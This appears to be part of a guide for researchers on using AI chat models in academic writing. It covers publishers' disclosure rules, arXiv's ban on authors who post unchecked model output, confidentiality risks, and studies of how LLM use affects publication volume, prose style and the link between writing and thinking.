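| Drafting | Amber for extensive writing support | Declare; unacceptable without a genuine intellectual contribution from the author |
| References | Red if fabricated | Declare if a tool selects, generates or edits them |
| Grammar and spelling | Green, but declare AI copy-editing | No declaration for basic checks |
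| Polishing | Green, but declare AI copy-editing | Declare substantive changes to sentence structure |

The rules on declaring light AI editing are the least settled. An earlier Springer Nature page, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, exempted AI copy-editing from declaration, but the publisher now requires authors to declare it. Weaver, McNeice and colleagues (2026) propose a looser rule in a draft international standard, *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure*. Authors would declare AI use if a peer would reasonably need to know about it to understand how they did the research or to judge its reliability. Spellchecking, grammar correction and polishing would generally be exempt if they do not affect meaning. The draft was open for consultation until October 2026. Until publishers agree, an author who declares all AI use beyond spellchecking is unlikely to break any of these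 rules.

These schemes also understate the risk of polishing. Springer Nature puts it in the green class, for uses that are probably "reversible and verifiable" and add no new intellectual content. But polishing can change how certain a claim sounds. When "may" becomes "is", the sentence keeps its structure, so authors submitting to Elsevier might not think to declare the change. The draft standard exempts polishing that doesn't change the meaning, but authors can check this only by comparing the two versions.

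### Who declares it

Very few authors declare AI use. He and Bu searched 75,172 full papers published since 2023 and found that 76, about 0.1%, mentioned AI writing help in the methods or acknowledgements. The share rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in early 2025. They estimate that by then about 40 papers showed statistical signs of AI use for each one that declared it.

That ratio exaggerates how many authors broke a rule. The method cannot distinguish polishing from drafting, and some journals exempt light editing. Some also ask for the declaration in a cover letter or the submission system, where the search could not find it. Still, the rules seem to have had little effect. AI use grew equally fast in journals with and without a policy. Two-thirds of the 76 papers appeared in journals with a policy, about the same as the share of journals that had one. The study lacked the dates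 when journals adopted their policies, so some policies may have been too new to have had an effect.

Authors may avoid disclosing their AI use because they fear that editors and reviewers will think less of the paper, but not disclosing it is also risky. The ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*, the position of an influential group of medical journal editors, asks authors to describe their AI use in both the cover letter and the paper, and warns that failing to do so may count as misconduct in some circumstances. Elsevier recommends keeping a record of prompts, outputs and tracked changes in case an editor asks.

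### Penalties for unchecked text

In May 2026, arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a model's output. The announcement, which 404 Media quoted, gave as examples hallucinated references and leftover remarks from the model, such as an offer to make further changes or an instruction to fill in a table with real numbers.

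Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, explained to CERN Courier (2026) how the ban works. A program flags suspect papers, and readers can report others. After a year the author can ask for reinstatement, but in some cases will have to submit peer-reviewed work, typically three times, before arXiv lifts the restriction. All co-authors who consented to the paper usually share responsibility for it. For collaborations of thousands, arXiv leaves the main sanction to the collaboration.

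This penalty matters most for drafting with references, but polishing can also lead to it, since an editing app can insert a reference that nobody asked for. One careless co-author can prevent the whole team from posting preprints for a year.

The rule targets the errors that are easiest to prove. A reference to a nonexistent paper shows that nobody opened that paper, but it doesn't quite show that the author used a model, because false references now spread from one reference list to another. Citing a real paper for something it does not support is at least as harmful to readers, but is rarely incontrovertible evidence of anything. Integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could police it at scale. arXiv's moderators had been missing most fabricated references. Elsevier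 has a milder sanction, under which fabricated references may lead to rejection.

### Pasting unpublished work into a chat window

When an author types text into an online chat model, the company that runs the model receives it. Depending on the terms of service, the company may store the text, share it with others or train later models on it. Elsevier calls a tool private if it keeps the text no longer than the service requires, does not train on it and does not pass it on. Free versions are often not private by default. Paid or institutional versions and models that run on a university's own computers are more likely to be private, but Elsevier advises checking the terms in every case.

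Its authors must also make sure that they give the tool no rights to their text beyond using it to provide the service, and that the terms don't restrict the output in ways that could interfere with publication. Springer Nature's green category allows authors to polish a paper with a chat model, but the publisher forbids sharing manuscripts with "unsecured or public AI systems".

The confidentiality risk depends on how much unpublished material a task needs. Asking for ideas on a broad topic reveals little, and polishing a paragraph reveals only that paragraph. Finding errors and judging quality expose the most because the author shares the full draft. These tasks are among the safest in other respects, since the model changes nothing in the paper. An author without access to a private tool can reduce the exposure by asking the model to check only one section or calculation.

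An author can choose to risk exposing her own ideas, but not other people's data. If a table in the hand-washing study lists the only two senior doctors on a ward, a reader who knows the hospital could identify them even without names. Her co-authors also have a say in whether she shares the draft with a model. Summarising published papers can also break a publisher's rules. Springer Nature tells authors not to put copyright-protected material in prompts, which, read literally, covers pasting in most paywalled articles.

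Reviewers have less freedom than authors to use AI. The ICMJE's *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process* treats a submitted manuscript as its authors' confidential property and warns editors that processing it with AI may breach confidentiality. Elsevier tells reviewers not to upload any part of a manuscript to AI tools. Springer Nature allows limited use of manuscript content in secure or institutionally approved tools.

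### More papers

Readers also face a growing number of papers, and accurate papers add to it as much as inaccurate ones. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints posted on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN between January 2018 and June 2024. It compared authors who began using LLMs with similar authors who did not, before and after adoption. Adopters' output rose by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN.

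To find adopters, the team had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts written before 2023 and compared how often each word appeared in the originals and in the rewrites. An invented example with one word shows how this works. Suppose "intricate" appears in 1 of every 1,000 human abstracts and in 10 of every 1,000 rewritten ones. If it appears in 2.8 of every 1,000 new abstracts, the share that a model has rewritten, a, follows from

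(1 − a) × 1 + a × 10 = 2.8, so a = 0.2

The estimate for the group can be accurate even though a judgment about one paper is unreliable. Of the 2.8 abstracts containing the word, the model wrote 2 and people wrote 0.8, so accusing every author who used the word would be wrong 29% of the time. The real method uses many words and is more accurate, but it has the same weakness. He and Bu needed only group estimates, but Kusumegi and colleagues had to judge each author, and they dated adoption from the first abstract whose score passed a threshold.

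Counting an author as an adopter after one flagged abstract creates a bias towards productive authors. If the method wrongly flags 2% of human abstracts, an author with one paper has a 2% chance of being wrongly counted as an adopter, and an author with ten papers has an 18% chance (1 − 0.98^10). Adoption also begins, by definition, in a month when the author posted something. The team acknowledges that authors choose whether to adopt and that the timing may depend on productivity. For example, an author with several nearly finished papers has more reason to start using a chat model. The increase in output persisted with other detection methods and thresholds, though its size varied.

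The method uses only abstracts, cannot identify which co-author used the model, and misses people who heavily edit the model's output. It also becomes outdated quickly. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) describes work by Geng and Trotta, who found that some words associated with ChatGPT later became rarer while others kept spreading, probably because authors adapted.

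More preprints are not necessarily more science. The same results can fill one paper or three, and referees have to read them all.

### When good prose stops being a signal

Editors and reviewers have always used the writing as a rough guide to the work behind it, on the assumption that someone who explains a result precisely has probably thought about it carefully. Kusumegi and colleagues tested whether the guide still works. They measured the complexity of an abstract with the Flesch formula, reversed so that higher means harder:

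reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

A chat model can quickly make a sentence harder to read while keeping much the same meaning. For example, it can turn "Phones reminded the nurses to wash their hands" into "Mobile notifications encouraged hand hygiene among nursing personnel." Both have eight words, but the first scores 82 on the Flesch Reading Ease scale, which is easy, and the second scores −13 because its words are longer.

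Among preprints without signs of LLM help, those with more complex abstracts were more likely to have appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024, whereas among LLM-assisted preprints they were less likely to have done so. The team found the same pattern when it counted promotional words instead of measuring complexity, and when it used referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to the 2024 ICLR conference instead of publication.

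Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that elaborate prose from LLMs often disguises weak research. The data also fit two other explanations. Reviewers may recognise a model's style and mark the paper down for it, whatever its content. Complex prose may also be a sign of light editing, and authors who edit lightly may be careless in other ways. Under any of these explanations, complex, polished prose is no longer the sign of quality it once was. Using LLMs for polishing, paraphrasing and drafting contributes to this change, which also hurts authors who use them honestly, because readers can infer less about them from their clear writing.

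The study plausibly warns that editors who can no longer judge a paper by its prose may rely on the author's reputation or university instead. That would hurt the newcomers whom chat models helped.

More encouragingly, adopters cited work that was on average 0.379 years more recent and slightly less cited, and they were 11.9% more likely to cite books. In tests, by contrast, models without search mostly named famous papers, and search tools may explain the difference. After Microsoft's Bing search engine gained a chat mode in February 2023, its users opened books on arXiv at a rate 26.3% higher than the change among Google's users would predict. According to AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026), the team counted only citations it could confirm as real.

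### Does everyone now write alike?

Even if each LLM-edited paper is good, readers might tire of papers that all sound alike. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) compared 20,259 papers on language technology from 2020 to 2022 with 17,501 from mid-2023 to the end of 2024. The later papers more often used "utilize" instead of "use", "comprehensive" instead of "good" and "subsequently" instead of "then".

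A field's vocabulary also changes with its subject, so the researchers made a comparison that kept the subject the same. They asked colleagues and students for the prompts they used to improve their writing, chose ten, and had GPT-3.5 apply them to 3,000 passages from 2022. The rewrites shifted towards many of the same general words as the later papers, but hardly any of the same technical terms. This is good evidence that LLMs caused part of the change in style.

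The change in style between older and newer papers is modest. A statistical model using 24 features of style could pick the later of two random paragraphs about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The same features explained 29% of the variation between original texts and GPT-3.5's rewrites, but only 5.6% between older papers and newer ones, which mix edited and unedited text.

Twenty specialists then compared 200 of the passages with their rewrites. On a scale where 2 is the strongest preference, they favoured the rewrites by 0.44 for clarity and 0.25 for excitement. The difference in trustworthiness was too small to be reliable. In interviews afterwards, five of the specialists were generally negative about LLM writing, even though the ratings overall favoured it. This may be because readers dislike the idea of LLM writing more than the writing itself.

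*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) analysed the full text of all 14,262 papers from CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, from 1982 to 2026. Words became longer and reading ease fell, but the shift began before authors had chat models. Vocabulary became more varied. Shared phrasing between papers rose from 2021 but returned to its historical level in 2026, and words typical of AI peaked around 2024 and then faded. The language-technology study ended in 2024, so it may have measured these changes near their peak.

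*Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) found a similar timeline for the variety that authors' first languages bring to their English papers. Programs trained to guess an author's first language from these papers now have F1 scores 10 to 12 points lower than before neural machine translation arrived around 2016. Most of the drop came before LLMs, and the later part was not statistically significant. Readers lose a little variety, but authors whose English used to mark them as foreign may be glad of the change.

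### Writing as thinking

The oldest objection to having a model write prose is that researchers often discover what they think by trying to put it in a sentence. In the hand-washing study, for example, a researcher who tries to explain why the doctors did not respond may find that she has two explanations and that her data can't separate them. She might then go back to the ward records. If a model writes the paragraph, it will supply a fluent explanation that hides this gap. Even if the explanation is right, she will not have tested it.

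People learn to notice overstated claims partly by writing and correcting their own. A doctoral student who has always delegated that work may never learn to notice them, and then she cannot check the model's text for them. In the risk formula, delegating today could raise the chance that she misses an error five years from now.

Defenders of chat models reply that much of the work of writing is not thinking. An experienced scientist learns little from choosing between "in" and "on" or cutting an abstract to 250 words. People writing in a second language have much more of this work to do, and it takes attention away from the argument. Kusumegi and colleagues found that output rose most among authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, with gains from 43.0% on arXiv to 89.3% on bioRxiv, compared with 23.7% to 46.2% for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. Names are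 a crude guide to first language, and these figures share the weaknesses of the rest of the study, but the pattern is what the defenders would expect.

Both sides can accept that using a model to correct articles such as "a" and "the" is harmless, and that letting it decide what the results mean is not. They disagree about the tasks in between, particularly outlining, polishing and drafting from notes, and about whether authors still control the meaning when a model chooses the words.

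Some experimental evidence supports the worry. In a study by Jakesch and colleagues, described by Kosch and colleagues, 1,506 people wrote with an assistant that favoured one side of a debate. The assistant shifted both what they wrote and the opinions they later reported. A scientist who lets a model draft her discussion section might likewise come to believe its interpretation. This possibility also weakens the publishers' assurance that judgement remains human, because people cannot declare an influence they have not noticed.

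Other experiments support the reply. Doshi and Hauser, also cited by Kosch and colleagues, found that access to a model's ideas improved people's individual stories, although it made the stories more alike. In the randomised trial of feedback on preprints, the increase in revision was mainly among authors outside English-speaking countries. The trial supports using a model to critique a draft more than to write one, because the authors received only comments and did the writing themselves.

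The claim about lost skill predicts that people who have used a model will write or reason worse without it than they did before. None of these experiments tested this by taking the model away afterwards. A good test would also have to last long enough for skills to fade, and follow students as well as established scientists, who learned to write without a model.

An author can get much of the language benefit of a model by writing the argument herself, in rough English or her first language, and then asking the model to correct or translate it. Elsevier asks authors to declare the translation and to have someone who knows both languages and the science check it.
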